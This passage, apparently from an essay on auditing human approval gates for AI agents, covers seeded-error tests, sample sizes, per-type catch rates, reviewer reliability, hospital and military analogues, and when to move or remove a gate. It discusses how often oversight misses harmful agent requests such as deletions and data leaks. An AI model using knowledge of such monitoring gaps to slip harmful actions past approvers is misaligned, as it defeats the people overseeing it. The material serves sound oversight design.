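Those figures assume that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to be alike. If each reviewer sees 20 errors and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.1, the required number of errors rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group would then need about 1,125 errors and 57 reviewers. If only one request in 50 is bad, each reviewer would have to judge 1,000 requests to see 20 errors. It can therefore be easier to recruit many people and show each of them one error, as Anthropic did.

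Rare kinds of error need separate samples. If only three of the 59 seeded errors are data leaks, catching all three is consistent with missing up to 63 percent of leaks. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 cases contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

An average detection rate can hide large differences between types of error. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested automated judges on 472 planted errors. One judge caught 99 percent of the citations that had been replaced with one from a different website, but only 68 percent of the altered values. The best judge caught 91 percent of all the errors but also flagged 12 percent of the unaltered items.

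After testing equal numbers of each type of harmful request, the team has to weight the results by how common each type is. Suppose approvers catch 90 percent of bad deletions and 50 percent of leaks. If nine out of ten harmful requests are deletions, the overall catch rate is 86 percent, rather than the 70 percent measured in the test. But if a leak does 20 times as much damage as a deletion, approvers prevent only about 62 percent of the damage.

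Testing individual reviewers takes longer than testing the gate. Buser and colleagues found that, when the average catch rate was below 90 percent, about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 threats. A developer who sees two seeded errors a day would need at least 80 working days to reach 0.8, so a team should usually use the results to fix the gate rather than to rank its staff.

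### Seeding errors in hospitals and military exercises

A seeded error in a hospital could harm a patient if it entered a real record. Evans and colleagues therefore gave their 100 added mammograms fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official reports. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and the radiologists consented in writing but did not know which cases were tests. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on an added mammogram, the researchers revealed that it was a test. No radiologist reported recognizing a test case before being told.

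Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits. That seems reasonable for mammograms, which radiologists can read hours or days later. Testing drug orders is riskier because nurses and pharmacists act on them quickly. A hospital shouldn't put a wrong dose in a real patient's chart, even briefly. It could send the pharmacy an order for a fictitious patient if software made it impossible to dispense the drug. The test would still take time away from real patients, so the hospital shouldn't test when the pharmacy is short of staff.

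People can reasonably accept occasional tests if they know about them in advance and the results don't lead to punishment. But tests can create bad habits. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that no fictional item is present. A pharmacist might likewise dismiss a strange but genuine order as another test. The safest rule is to treat every suspicious order as real until the system confirms that it is a test.

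Armed forces shouldn't plant false targets in a live queue, because one failure to withdraw a target could kill people. An exercise on a separate network with no connection to weapons is much safer. It could include an old target folder on a building that later became a school, and recent images that show the change. Officers should have no more time per target than they would in a real campaign. They would still know it was an exercise, so they would probably catch more of the errors than they would in a war.

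### When to move or remove a gate

A gate that fails the mechanical audit needs repair before anyone relies on it. Until then it may be worse than no gate, because people at earlier stages may be less careful if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

A gate with a low catch rate can still be worth keeping. Suppose approvers spend ten seconds on each of 2,000 requests a month, two of which are harmful, and catch 3 of 60 seeded errors. At that 5% catch rate, they prevent an average of 0.1 harms a month for about 5.6 hours of work. If each harm would lose 500 hours of work, the gate saves about 50 hours a month on average, so it is worth keeping if the only alternative is no check at all.

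But approvers might prevent more harm by spending the same 5.6 hours elsewhere. If software could pick out 100 requests that included one of the two harmful ones, approvers would have over three minutes for each. Catching only 30 percent of the harmful requests they saw would then prevent three times as much harm as the current gate does. If so, the team should move the gate, even though the current one is worth the time it takes.

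The results for each type of error suggest where to move the approval gate. If approvers catch most wrong commands but almost no wrong plans, the team should add a gate at the planning stage. If approvers miss wrong plans there too, the team should change what they see and test again. If that doesn't help, the team would do better to make the action reversible or remove the agent's permission to perform it.

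Before removing a gate, the team should check whether it also serves another purpose, such as obtaining a patient's consent.
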